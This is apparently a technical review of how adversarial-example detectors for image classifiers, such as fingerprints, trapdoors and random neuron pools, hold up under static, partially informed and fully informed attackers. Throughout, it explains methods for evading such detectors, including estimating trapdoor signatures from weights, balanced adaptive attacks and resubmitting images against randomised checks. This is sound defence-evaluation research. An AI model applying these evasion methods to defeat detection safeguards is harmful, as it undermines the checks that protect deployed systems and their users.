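Shan and colleagues ran six attacks on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, German road signs, faces and CIFAR-10 objects. Four of the attacks were FGSM, PGD, SPSA and Carlini-Wagner. The fifth, Elastic Net, is a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The sixth, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), substitutes an approximation for any layer that blocks gradients, then runs PGD.

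The six attacks are less varied than they seem. Shan and colleagues call BPDA the strongest known attack, but their networks have no layers that block gradients, so it should behave much like ordinary PGD, which they ran with the same settings.

Without the detector, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. With a trapdoor for every class and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the detector caught at least 94.0 per cent of adversarial examples for every combination of task and attack. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent it caught at least 88.3 per cent, so the largest share of missed attacks roughly doubled. When only one class was protected, the minimum detection rates were similar, at 93.8 and 89 per cent respectively.

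A control experiment supports the explanation that attacks fall into the trapdoors. In a road-sign network with trapdoors, the activations of adversarial examples were much closer to the signature than those of ordinary images. In the same kind of network without trapdoors, there was no clear difference, so the trapdoors caused the separation.

An outside group obtained a similar result with Shan and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 model. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255, run as a baseline for a stronger attack. The FGSM attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6 per cent, and the detector's AUC was 0.994.

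Even an attacker who doesn't know about trapdoors can benefit from trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 6 per cent chance of going undetected, 50 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one adversarial example through. The defender would see dozens of alarms, but would have to act on them to stop the attacker.

### Trapdoors compared with other detectors

Shan and colleagues compared trapdoors with the detectors LID, feature squeezing and MagNet. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it, and flags the original if the network's output changes too much. MagNet combines a detector with a component meant to turn adversarial examples back into ordinary images.

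The table shows the lowest detection rate across the six attacks, with the average in brackets, all in per cent.

| Detector | Digits | Road signs | CIFAR-10 | Faces | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 94 (97) | 45 (80) | 33 (78) | 59 (80) | 5 |
| MagNet | 83 (94) | 89 (95) | 82 (93) | 89 (95) | 4.7 to 7.9 |
| LID | 86 (92) | 67 (90) | 79 (90) | 72 (85) | 5 |
| Trapdoors | 94 (98) | 96 (97) | 94 (97) | 95 (98) | 5 |

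Shan and colleagues report an average of 90 per cent for feature squeezing on road signs, but the six rates they list average 80 per cent. They also give LID's lowest rate as 72 per cent in the text, but their table includes a rate of 67 per cent.

Trapdoors had an average detection rate only 2 to 5 points higher than MagNet's, though MagNet raised more false alarms on three of the four tasks. The lowest detection rate across attacks matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the attack. Trapdoors had a much higher lowest rate than all three alternatives on every task except digits, where feature squeezing did equally well.

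The largest difference appeared when Shan and colleagues raised the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack. At a setting of 50, LID caught fewer than 2 per cent of adversarial examples on each of the four tasks, while trapdoors caught 97 to 100 per cent at every setting from 0 to 100. They suggest that a high-confidence attack is less likely to stop in a small natural dip in the loss and more likely to follow the strong shortcut the trapdoor provides.

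Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) had already found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that LID performed poorly when the confidence of an ordinary attack varied. A good result against an attacker who ignores the detector can therefore depend on a single attack setting.

LID cannot serve as a common baseline for comparing fingerprints with trapdoors. In Shan and colleagues' tests, it caught 92 per cent of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, which implies an AUC of at least 87 per cent. In the fingerprint tests, its AUC for the same attack and dataset was 82 per cent. The perturbation budgets also differ. On MNIST, Shan and colleagues allowed FGSM to change each pixel by 8/255, or about 0.03, whereas the fingerprint tests allowed 0.4.

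### Searching at random

According to their appendix, Dathathri and colleagues (2019) randomly sampled a million points around each of 100 MNIST images, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and half a million around each of 50 CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by up to 0.25. That is 125 million points in total, so the search was apparently smaller than the billion points mentioned in their main text.

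Some of these points fooled the classifier near 52 of the MNIST images and 47 of the CIFAR-10 images. For each of these images, Dathathri and colleagues recorded the lowest fingerprint loss among those points. On CIFAR-10, this loss was roughly 10 times as high as for most clean images. On MNIST, it was 3 to 30 times as high, leaving aside one clean image that also had a high loss. They conclude that fingerprinting removes most adversarial examples and that query-based attacks would be extremely difficult.

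The experiment is too weak for these conclusions. For 48 of the MNIST images, a million random points around the image included no adversarial example, detected or undetected. Yet BIM, with a somewhat larger budget of 0.4, reduced the classifier's accuracy on MNIST to zero. If random sampling so often misses ordinary adversarial examples, its failure to find undetected ones is weak evidence that a directed search would also fail.

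Random changes mostly cancel out, as in the earlier example of sevens and ones. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that for a linear classifier, random noise typically causes an error only when it is about √d times as long as the shortest change that would, where d is the number of pixel values. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same scaling for uniform noise, the kind Dathathri and colleagues sampled. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the factor is about 55.

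The CIFAR-10 search also missed the region that matters. The standard attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.05. A change drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25 has a one in five chance of being that small, so the chance that all 3,072 changes are small enough is

0.2³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻²¹⁴⁷.

None of the 25 million points was within the attack budget. They were photographs with heavy noise, and the experiment mainly shows that the detector would reject such photographs when they fool the classifier.

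An attacker who relies on queries can choose a starting point instead of searching for one at random. To get a photograph of a cat classified as a dog, the attacker can start from a real photograph of a dog, which the detector will probably accept, and change it step by step towards the cat. Random sampling cannot show how close to the cat the attacker could get before the detector flags the image.

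### False alarms when attacks are rare

In most applications, attacks would be far rarer than in these tests. The detector in the earlier example had a true-positive rate of 94 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. In a balanced test, 95 per cent of its alarms would be real. With one attack for every 100 ordinary images, it raised five false alarms per attack. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, it raises 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms per attack, and only about one alarm in 530 is real.

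Security researchers call the failure to account for this the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it for network intrusion detection in 2000, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists it among common pitfalls. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most intrusion detectors based on machine learning still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000.

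Newer detectors of adversarial examples have been moving unevenly towards stricter thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) still uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with a target false-positive rate of 2 per cent. *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports detection at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) present a detector for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It caught 99.97 per cent of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images, a rate of 0.027 per cent.

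The table applies these rates to a stream in which one input in 10,000 is an attack. For trapdoors, it uses the lowest detection rates obtained with every class protected.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms per attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 5% | 94.0% | 500 | 0.19% |
| Trapdoors | 2% | 88.3% | 200 | 0.44% |
| Wan and Yang | 0.027% | 99.97% | 2.7 | 27% |

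Wan and Yang also used attacks that did not take the detector into account, and they trained the detector on PGD attacks with the same budget. Their result is therefore no better evidence about informed attackers than the earlier ones, but it shows that a static test with enough clean images can measure false alarms at a useful rate.

The fingerprint tests were too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough. They used about 1,130 clean CIFAR-10 images, so even if a threshold raised no false alarms on them, the true rate could be as high as about 27 in 10,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, there could still be about 27 false alarms for every attack.

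## Experiments with partially informed attackers

A partially informed attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it without having its exact references. Fingerprints did well in most tests against such attackers, but the attackers in those tests never tried to work out the fingerprints from the network's weights. Trapdoors did well too, until an attacker estimated their signatures from the network's behaviour.

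### Averaging over possible fingerprints

Dathathri and colleagues gave an attacker the weights of a fingerprinted CIFAR-10 network and the distribution from which they had randomly drawn the fingerprints, but not the actual perturbations or output changes. Over 50,000 steps, the attacker altered each image to fool the classifier and reduce the fingerprint loss, sampling a new set of fingerprints at every step, following the EOT approach of averaging over random draws. The AUC was 100.00 per cent, meaning that the detector ranked every adversarial image as more suspicious than every ordinary one. Against an attacker who also knew the exact output changes, but not the perturbations, the AUC was 99.85 per cent.

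Both scores are higher than the 98.87 per cent for the standard Carlini-Wagner attack, which ignores the detector. The comparison is not exact, because the network tested against the standard attack had fixed output changes. But an informed attacker can always ignore what they know, so a well-designed informed attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the detector.

The likely explanation is that averaging is the wrong attack here. It suits defences that draw new random numbers for every input, because an image that succeeds against most draws will probably succeed against the next. The owner of a fingerprinted network trains it on a single draw, and other draws from the same distribution contain no information about that one.

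The effect on the attack is easy to calculate. Let F be the network's response to a sampled perturbation and Δy a sampled output change. Each entry of Δy lies uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, so it averages zero, and the attacker samples it independently of the perturbation. The average squared mismatch is therefore

E‖F − Δy‖² = E‖F‖² + E‖Δy‖².

The last term is 10 × 1/12 ≈ 0.83 for every image, so the attacker can reduce the total only by making F smaller, which means finding an image around which the output hardly changes. But the detector checks for changes with a typical length of √0.83 ≈ 0.91. If the output doesn't change, the mismatch is about 0.91, as if the network had never learned the fingerprints. The attack therefore pushes images towards what the detector rejects.

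The attacker gains little from knowing the output changes without knowing which perturbation each one belongs to. The best single response to all of them is their average, which for 30 random output changes typically has a length of only 0.17.

### What 100 images can establish

Both tests used 100 images. A detector with a true miss rate of p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ chance of catching all 100 attacks, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent. So even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In their main tests, Dathathri and colleagues discarded images that the classifier already got wrong. If they did so here, about 85 images remained and the limit rises to 3.5 per cent.

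An AUC of 99.85 per cent allows for more misses. The 100 adversarial and 100 ordinary images form 10,000 pairs, and the detector ranked about 15 of these in the wrong order. At a threshold that raised no false alarms, it could have missed up to 15 attacks, each ranked below a single ordinary image. If the threshold raised five false alarms, each missed attack would account for at least five wrongly ordered pairs, so the detector would have missed at most three.

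These limits apply only to the tested attack. A different attack on the same network could have a much higher miss rate.

### Surrogates with their own fingerprints

Another attacker knew the fingerprint distribution but not the network's weights. It trained three surrogate networks, each with fingerprints drawn from that distribution, and made images that fooled the surrogates and evaded their detectors. Of these images, 45.1 per cent failed to fool the real classifier. For the rest, Dathathri and colleagues report a detection AUC of 94.72 per cent.

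The table compares this result with others on CIFAR-10, including ordinary FGSM and BIM-b attacks on a fingerprinted surrogate.

| What the attacker had | How the attacker made the images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Standard attacks on a fingerprinted surrogate | 99.35–99.43% |
| Training data and fingerprint distribution | Attack on three surrogates and their detectors | 94.72% |
| Weights | Standard Carlini-Wagner attack | 98.87% |
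| Weights and fingerprint distribution | Averaging over sampled fingerprints | 100.00% |
| Weights, fingerprint distribution and exact output changes | Averaging over sampled perturbations | 99.85% |

When the attacker targeted the surrogates' detectors as well as their classifiers, the real detector ranked an ordinary image as more suspicious than an adversarial one in 5.3 per cent of pairs, about eight times as often as when the attacker ignored the surrogates' detectors. By the bound used earlier, the resulting AUC of 94.72 per cent guarantees only that, at some threshold, the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to at most 33 per cent.

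The most successful attacker in the table did not have the weights. An attacker with the weights could train the same surrogates and also check which images fool the real classifier before submitting any. So if the tested networks were comparable, the AUC against the best attacker with the weights is at most 94.72 per cent, and the two scores near 100 per cent result from poorly chosen attacks.

The surrogate test run by Dathathri and colleagues is evidence that they overstate their conclusion that keeping the fingerprints safe ensures robustness. They also used only three surrogates, and an attacker who trained more might find images that evade fingerprinted networks in general.

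### Attacking trapdoors through other models

Shan and colleagues first tested attackers who tried to avoid the trapdoors by working on a different network. Some of these attackers had the defended network's weights and knew that it contained trapdoors, but did not know the patterns. They used existing tools for finding and removing backdoors.

One such tool removes redundant neurons to try to remove the backdoor with them. This pruning lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 32 per cent, and attacks computed on the pruned network fooled the original less than 5 per cent of the time. Another tool, Neural Cleanse, looks for classes that behave differently from the others, but fails if more than 36 per cent of classes have backdoors. It found no trapdoors in networks where every class had one. But Neural Cleanse is meant to reveal whether a network has a backdoor, so an attacker who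 already knows that every class has one doesn't need it.

A road-sign classifier had a trapdoor for only one class. An attacker without access to its weights queried it with synthetic images and trained a surrogate model on its outputs. The surrogate learned the trapdoor along with the ordinary task, so standard attacks on the surrogate also converged towards the trapdoor. For each of the six attacks tested, the detector caught more than 95 per cent of the resulting images at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

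This result offers limited reassurance because the attacker did not try to evade the detector. In addition, the surrogate could inherit the trapdoor only because the classifier's answers contained information about it, so the trapdoor fails Carlini and colleagues' condition that queries must not reveal the secret.

The two remaining attackers of this kind knew more. One knew the exact trapdoor and trained it out of a copy of the network, which reduced the trapdoor's success rate from 99 per cent to about 2 per cent. The other had a copy of the network from before the owner added the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues call both attackers oracles, but neither used the signature to evade the detector. The table shows how often their images made the trapdoored network return the attacker's chosen class.

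| Task | Attacks computed on the network with the trapdoor trained out | Attacks computed on the original clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 0–4.7% | 0–3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0–6.7% | 0–2.8% |
| Faces | 0–4.1% | 0–2.1% |

The first of these attackers evaded the detector, which flagged only 7.4 per cent of the adversarial road-sign images, barely more than the 5 per cent of ordinary images it flags by mistake. The attack still failed, because the images rarely fooled the trapdoored classifier.

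Shan and colleagues infer that removing or avoiding the trapdoor is futile, because adding it changes the network too much for attacks to carry over. The tests do not fully support this. The success rates include only images that produced the attacker's chosen class, so an attacker who would accept any error might have succeeded more often. The tests also lack a comparison with two ordinary networks trained on the same data. If targeted attacks rarely carried over between those either, the low success rates would have little to do with trapdoors.

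A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who has the deployed network's weights, because the attacker can test images on a private copy and submit only those that fool it. On road signs, 4.7 per cent of the FGSM images fooled the trapdoored classifier. Most of these would go undetected, provided they are no easier to detect than the rest.

### Estimating the signature

The attack that broke the basic trapdoor defence exploited the trapdoors. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) found that ordinary attacks on a trapdoored network resemble the trapdoor. Even if the owner never discloses the signature, an attacker with the weights can therefore estimate it closely enough to evade the detector.

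Shan and colleagues confirmed that this attack defeats a detector with one trapdoor per class and a signature covering every neuron in the layer. They then tested the attack on MNIST against the two additions described earlier, random neuron sampling and several trapdoors per class. The attacker knew how many trapdoors each class had, but not what they were.

Extra trapdoors alone helped only slightly. When the detector also compared a random 5 per cent of the neurons, the share of the attack's images that both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector fell below 40 per cent. Against attackers who ignored the trapdoors, the basic detector had missed at most 6 per cent of adversarial images on the same task.

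The 40 per cent figure is imprecise because Shan and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and ran ten attacks on each network. If each attack produced one image, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 54 per cent. They also attribute part of the improvement to errors in the attacker's estimate of the signatures, and expect that an attacker could reduce these errors with more effort. They call the results preliminary and report none for larger images. Carlini did not analyse the amended defence.

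### Withheld and inferable secrets

The attacker in these tests was not given the signature, but that does not mean the attacker could not find it out. A secret is inferable if the attacker can reconstruct it from the network's weights or outputs. A withheld secret leaves no trace in anything the attacker can observe, so the attacker has to steal or guess it.

The random choice of neurons is a withheld secret because the owner makes it after training. The attacker can infer the signature, however, so guarding it more carefully would not help. Retraining the network with a new trapdoor would not help either, because the attacker could estimate the new signature in the same way.

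It is unclear whether an attacker who has the weights could recover the secret perturbations used for fingerprints. Training leaves a trace of them in the weights, because the output has to change unusually fast along each one. Ordinary attacks follow directions in which the output changes quickly, so they may even drift towards these perturbations. But the attacker has to separate 30 directions from everything else the network has learned, and random output changes would make this harder.

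Only an experiment can settle how hard it is to infer the fingerprints from the weights, and no independent group appears to have published one. The tests by Dathathri and colleagues do not settle it, because their averaging attack uses the weights only to alter images, not to learn about the fingerprints. Trapdoors also passed several tests before someone tried to infer the secret, which is a reason for caution.

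Cryptographers have proposed planted secrets that are supposed to be undetectable even to someone who has the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) tests one in a simple type of model, which passes its input through fixed random waves before a linear classifier. The tests compare the weights of backdoored and clean models, and their outputs on fixed sets of ordinary inputs. They don't cover an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers, which is the more relevant kind for a detector deployed online. Nobody has yet built a fingerprint or trapdoor detector on such a construction.

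### Drawing from a large pool

If an attacker might infer a secret trained into the network, the owner can rely instead on random choices made after training. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, by Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, takes this approach. Each of its fingerprints is the average activation of 50 randomly chosen neurons in the last layers of an ordinary classifier, not a prescribed response to perturbations.

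To build the pool for a class, the owner computes many such averages on ordinary images of that class and on attacked images that the classifier assigns to it. The owner keeps a fingerprint if the two groups have clearly different means. At test time, the detector draws fingerprints at random from the pool for the predicted class. It models each value with two normal distributions, one for ordinary images and one for attacked images, and flags the input if the values together fit the distributions for attacked images much better.

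The attacker is assumed to know the classifier, the method and the whole pool of fingerprints, but not which ones the detector will draw. The random draw is meant to stop the attacker from testing images on a private copy of the detector until one goes undetected, because an image that passes one draw may fail the next.

Fisher and colleagues tested the method on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with two classifiers and two standard attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it detected about 99 per cent of attacks on Inception V3, a convolutional network, and about 97 per cent of those on a vision transformer. Across all settings and three decision rules, detection rates ranged from 93.6 to 99.9 per cent.

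None of these attacks took the detector into account, so the results apply to a static attacker. The tests also favoured the detector because the owner had fitted the pool to the same attack used in testing, and because the attacks stopped once the classifier was 70 per cent confident in the wrong class.

Fisher and colleagues also sampled 100,000 fingerprints and used the 20 that worked best on the training images, rather than 20 drawn at random. This selection matters because weaker fingerprints catch far fewer attacks. Suppose each of 20 independent fingerprints separates the means of ordinary and attacked images by one standard deviation. Together, the 20 separate the means by √20 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent puts the threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, so the detector catches about 98 per cent of attacks, close to the reported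 figures. If randomly drawn fingerprints separated the means by only half a standard deviation each, 20 of them would catch 46 per cent, and the detector would need 80 to catch 98 per cent.

Fisher and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their method is the first randomised detector for attackers who know the system, but two groups had published similar ideas in 2020. Shan and colleagues used neuron sampling. Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, trained 32 small classifiers, each on the activations of a different random set of 64 neurons, and picked one at random for every input. Choosing from the pool instead of using a single classifier changed the AUC against standard attacks by at most 0.01.

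Eniser and colleagues argue that no attacker could tailor an image to every classifier in a pool, because the pool can be arbitrarily large and its classifiers use different neurons. They did not test this. They also assume that the attacker has to defeat each classifier separately. All the classifiers use activations from the same network, so an image whose activations resemble those of an ordinary image would pass most of them at once. Averaging over random draws from the pool is the right attack here, because the detector makes a new draw for each input.

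The trapdoor experiments on MNIST come closest to a direct test. Random sampling made evasion harder, but the attacker's success rate still reached about 40 per cent.

### Submitting the same image again

Making a new random draw for every input creates a weakness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If a randomised defence handles the image correctly with probability p each time, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. A fixed defence gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

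Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. In tests on CIFAR-10, a version that reused the same noise for every image withstood repeated submissions better than the random version. It did so even when each answer combined 100 noisy copies, the number used in the original work.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors. If an adversarial image has a 40 per cent chance of evading each new random set of neurons, it has a 92 per cent chance of evading at least one in five submissions. Even if the chance per draw is only 1.3 per cent, 100 submissions give it a 73 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice the chance would vary between adversarial images, since some would fail against almost every draw and others against hardly any. The attacker would also set off many alarms, which helps a defender who can block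 the account.

Randomness can still improve robustness. Lucas and colleagues also tested a defence that adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to clean it up. It classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly with fresh noise, 83 per cent when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67 per cent with a single fixed pattern. They emphasise that most of the robustness remained without randomness, but fixing the noise reduced accuracy on attacked images by 21 percentage points.

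As a compromise, a detector's owner can draw the neurons at random once, keep the choice secret and replace it from time to time. Between replacements, the same image always gets the same verdict, and the attacker can't check it on a private copy of the detector. But the attacker learns a little about the current choice from each verdict, so the owner has to replace it before the attacker learns too much.

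### Secret detectors since 2025

Recent work on keyed detectors mostly assumes that the secret is kept from the attacker. *SPRINT* (2025) describes a detector that identifies which image generator produced a picture. The paper's assumed attacker knows the method and the candidate generators, and may build surrogate detectors with their own secrets, much like the attacker who trained three fingerprinted surrogates. But this attacker never queries the deployed detector, and the analysis counts any attack optimised against the true detector as a leak of the secret. A detector that is secure under these assumptions could still fail against an attacker who can submit images and see the results.

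The prime-rounding detector of Kaul and colleagues keeps its secret bits outside the classifier, so attackers cannot recover them from the weights. It was still less accurate against attackers who knew the design than against most standard attacks.

One possible reason is that keeping the bits secret hides very little, because they only decide whether each pixel value is rounded down or up to a prime. If the detector scales pixel values to whole numbers up to 10,000, as in one of the paper's examples, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart. Two detectors with different bits would then round a pixel to values at most 0.0036 apart, which is less than one brightness level. An attacker could probably choose bits at random and practise on a detector that behaves almost exactly like the real one.

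For comparison, the detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) has no secret, and its AUC was 79 to 81 per cent against fully informed attackers with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

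## Experiments with fully informed attackers

Any detection that still works against a fully informed attacker does not depend on secrecy. Strong enough attacks left both fingerprints and trapdoors with very little ability to detect adversarial examples. Earlier tests had suggested that both defenses worked better than this, but those tests used weaker attacks, even though the attackers knew just as much.

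### Six attacks on fingerprints

In the 2018 version of their paper, Dathathri and colleagues tested one fully informed attacker on CIFAR-10. They gave a Carlini-Wagner attack the exact fingerprints and had it search for images that both fooled the classifier and matched the fingerprints. They started with 1,024 test images and dropped those the classifier got wrong, which would leave about 870. The AUC was 98.79 per cent. They called the method robust even against this attacker but left open whether a stronger attack could fool it.

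That figure was a warning sign, because the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, which ignores the detector, had produced an AUC of 98.87 per cent. Knowing every fingerprint therefore lowered the AUC by only 0.08 points, although the fingerprints in the two tests may have differed in size.

For the 2019 version, Dathathri and colleagues ran five adaptive attacks: versions of FGSM, BIM-b and SPSA, and two versions of Carlini-Wagner. The table shows the detector's AUC, in per cent, against each attack and against the same attack when it was not adapted to the detector.

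| Attack | MNIST, detector ignored | MNIST, fingerprints known | CIFAR-10, detector ignored | CIFAR-10, fingerprints known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0 | 99.91 | 99.96 | 99.99 |
| BIM-b | 99.98 | 99.37 | 99.95 | 99.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.74 | 95.04 and 99.17 | 98.87 | 97.19 and 97.56 |
| SPSA | Not tested | 99.94 | Not tested | 99.99 |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM did slightly worse with the fingerprints than without them, which, as with the averaging attack, points to a poorly designed attack.

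Another weakness of the MNIST results is that Dathathri and colleagues used one size and number of fingerprints against FGSM and SPSA, and a different combination against the other attacks. A real defender has to choose one network before knowing which attack will be used.

Dathathri and colleagues then examined why the attacks were failing. Progress towards fooling the classifier kept undoing progress towards matching the fingerprints, and vice versa, so the search oscillated. They built a sixth attack that balanced the two aims, and the AUC fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. This attack changed each pixel by at most 0.031, whereas FGSM, BIM-b and SPSA could use up to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Dathathri and colleagues do not state the dataset or the number of images for this test, but 0.031 is a common limit for CIFAR-10.

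They conclude that the detector could hardly tell these adversarial examples from real images, but an AUC of 50 per cent does not quite imply that. The AUC would also be 50 per cent if half of the attacked images looked more suspicious than every ordinary image and the other half looked less suspicious. The detector could then catch half of the attacks without a false alarm, though the other half would still get through.

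### What the high scores measured

All six attackers knew the fingerprints. The sixth succeeded because it searched better, with a budget no larger than the one the others had when they failed. Adversarial examples that could evade the detector therefore existed near the test images even when it scored 95 per cent and above, and those scores measured how often the earlier attacks failed to find them.

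The SPSA result shows how a standard check for gradient masking can miss this kind of failure. SPSA doesn't use the model's gradients, but it had to balance the same two aims as the other attacks, which is probably why it failed.

The sixth attack found undetected adversarial examples while changing each pixel by at most 0.031, an eighth of the distance that Dathathri and colleagues had sampled on CIFAR-10. This also refutes their conclusion, based on random sampling, that fingerprinting removes most adversarial examples. Fingerprinting may well make such examples a tiny share of the points around an image, but an attack succeeds if it finds one of them.

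Dathathri and colleagues also used this attack in their tests of partially informed attackers, so comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much fingerprints depend on secrecy. The AUC was 94.72 per cent when the attacker had only the three surrogates, but about 50 per cent, no better than chance, when the attacker had the exact fingerprints. The comparison probably overstates the value of secrecy, because the attacker with the surrogates also lacked the real network's weights.

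### Trapdoors with a known signature

Shan and colleagues used one of Carlini's two attacks to test their defense against an attacker who knew the exact trapdoors, and therefore their signatures. They ran the test on MNIST, with every class protected.

Nearly 90 per cent of attempts fooled the classifier and escaped detection when the detector compared all the neurons in the layer, but only 40 per cent did when it compared a random 5 per cent of them. Planting several trapdoors per class made only a slight difference. Shan and colleagues accept that the attack breaks the basic version of their defence.

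The attacker in the 40 per cent result knew the signature but not which neurons the detector would compare. Some of the remaining protection therefore came from keeping that choice secret, and an attacker who also knew it should do better. Keeping the signature secret added little protection, since an attacker who only estimated it was nearly as successful.

Two independent re-evaluations went further. In 2020, Carlini reduced the AUC of the basic version to 0.02 while staying within the original perturbation budget. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the version with neuron sampling on CIFAR-10 and succeeded in 92 to 93 per cent of attempts, even at a false-positive rate of 50 per cent.

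An AUC of 0.02 means that in 98 per cent of pairs, the detector scored the ordinary image as more suspicious than the adversarial one. Reversing the rule would not fix the detector, because it would then accept the trapdoor-like images that ordinary attacks produce.

The CIFAR-10 result is just as far below chance. The trapdoor detector caught at most 8 per cent of the attacks, whereas flagging half of all images at random would catch 50 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 50 per cent.

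Attacks succeeded 40 per cent of the time on MNIST and more than 90 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The difference may come from the data, but the attackers also had different access. Bryniarski and colleagues assume that the attacker has direct access to the detector, and they describe a version of the detector that leaves out the same neurons when it builds the signature and when it checks an image. Their result therefore does not show how well trapdoors would work if the owner kept drawing new neurons that the attacker could not see.

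### A detector with nothing embedded

The failures do not seem limited to embedded references. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) also probe the network around each input, but they use an ordinary classifier and look for two properties that natural images already have.

Random noise rarely changes how a network classifies a natural photograph, but a deliberate attack changes the classification within a few steps because the photograph lies close to a decision boundary in some direction. The detector therefore runs a noise check, which measures how much the output changes when it adds random noise, and a distance check, which attacks the image and counts the steps needed to change its class. It rejects the image if the noise changes the output too much or the attack takes too many steps.

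The checks are meant to be hard to pass together. An adversarial example just across the boundary tends to fail the noise check, because noise can push it back. The attacker can prevent that by moving the image deeper into the wrong class, but then it fails the distance check because it is too far from the boundary.

Yu and colleagues designed an attack to satisfy both checks and ran several versions on 1,000 ImageNet images. At a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, the noise check alone caught only 7 per cent of the images from one version, and the distance check alone caught 21 per cent from another. The combined detector caught at least 49 per cent from every version. On CIFAR-10, its lowest detection rate was 37 per cent.

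Catching 49 per cent is a modest result, since guessing would have caught 20 per cent, but the test was demanding. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255, and many of the images were visibly distorted. Under the same conditions, feature squeezing caught almost none of the attacks aimed at it.

This detector has no planted secret, but it still worked better when the attacker didn't know about it. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and with the same budget, it caught at least 68 per cent of ImageNet attacks not designed to evade it. Against the informed attack, its lowest detection rate was 26 per cent.

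In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two co-authors circumvented this detector and twelve other published defences, all of which their inventors had tested against adaptive attacks.

### Why tests of detectors overstate robustness

A detector is harder to test than a plain classifier. An attack on a classifier only has to cause an error within the perturbation budget, but if there is also a detector, the attack must avoid detection too, and these aims often conflict. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that an attack can use too much of its budget on one of them. It may produce an image that easily passes the detector but that the classifier still labels correctly. The experimenter then records a failed attack and credits the detector with stopping it.

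Dathathri and colleagues saw this conflict in their first five attacks. A similar conflict may have arisen with trapdoors. In an earlier version of their paper, Shan and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks of their own and found both largely ineffective. They also tried the standard kind of attack that Carlini later used successfully, and Carlini could not explain why theirs had failed.

The results can also depend heavily on how the experimenter tunes the attack. Yu and colleagues ran six versions on CIFAR-10, and at a false-positive rate of 20 per cent the detector caught between 37 and 99.8 per cent of the images, depending on the version. If they had run only the weakest version, they could have reported nearly perfect detection against a fully informed attacker. They rightly took the lowest figure as their result, but a stronger attack would have lowered it further.

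Incentives probably make this worse. The people who test a new detector usually designed it, so they have more reason to fix a detector that fails than an attack that fails. Dathathri and colleagues deserve credit for continuing to work on the attack after five versions had produced results that favored their detector.

### A separately trained verifier

By 2026, some researchers were training detectors on informed attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe a verifier, a second network that checks the classifier's answers. It starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on adversarial examples that fool the classifier and are also designed to mislead the current version of the verifier. The verifier learns to assign each example its original class. At test time, the detector rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose.

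Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that a credible test should attack each detector directly, check that the images stay within the budget and report how often the attack fools the classifier. In their tests, at least 96 per cent of attacks fooled the classifier. They collected 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each test, all within the budget. The table shows the share of these that the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of objects at a higher resolution than those in CIFAR-10.

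| Adaptive attack | Budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| APGD, a self-tuning form of PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38.6% | 42.1% | 47.0% |
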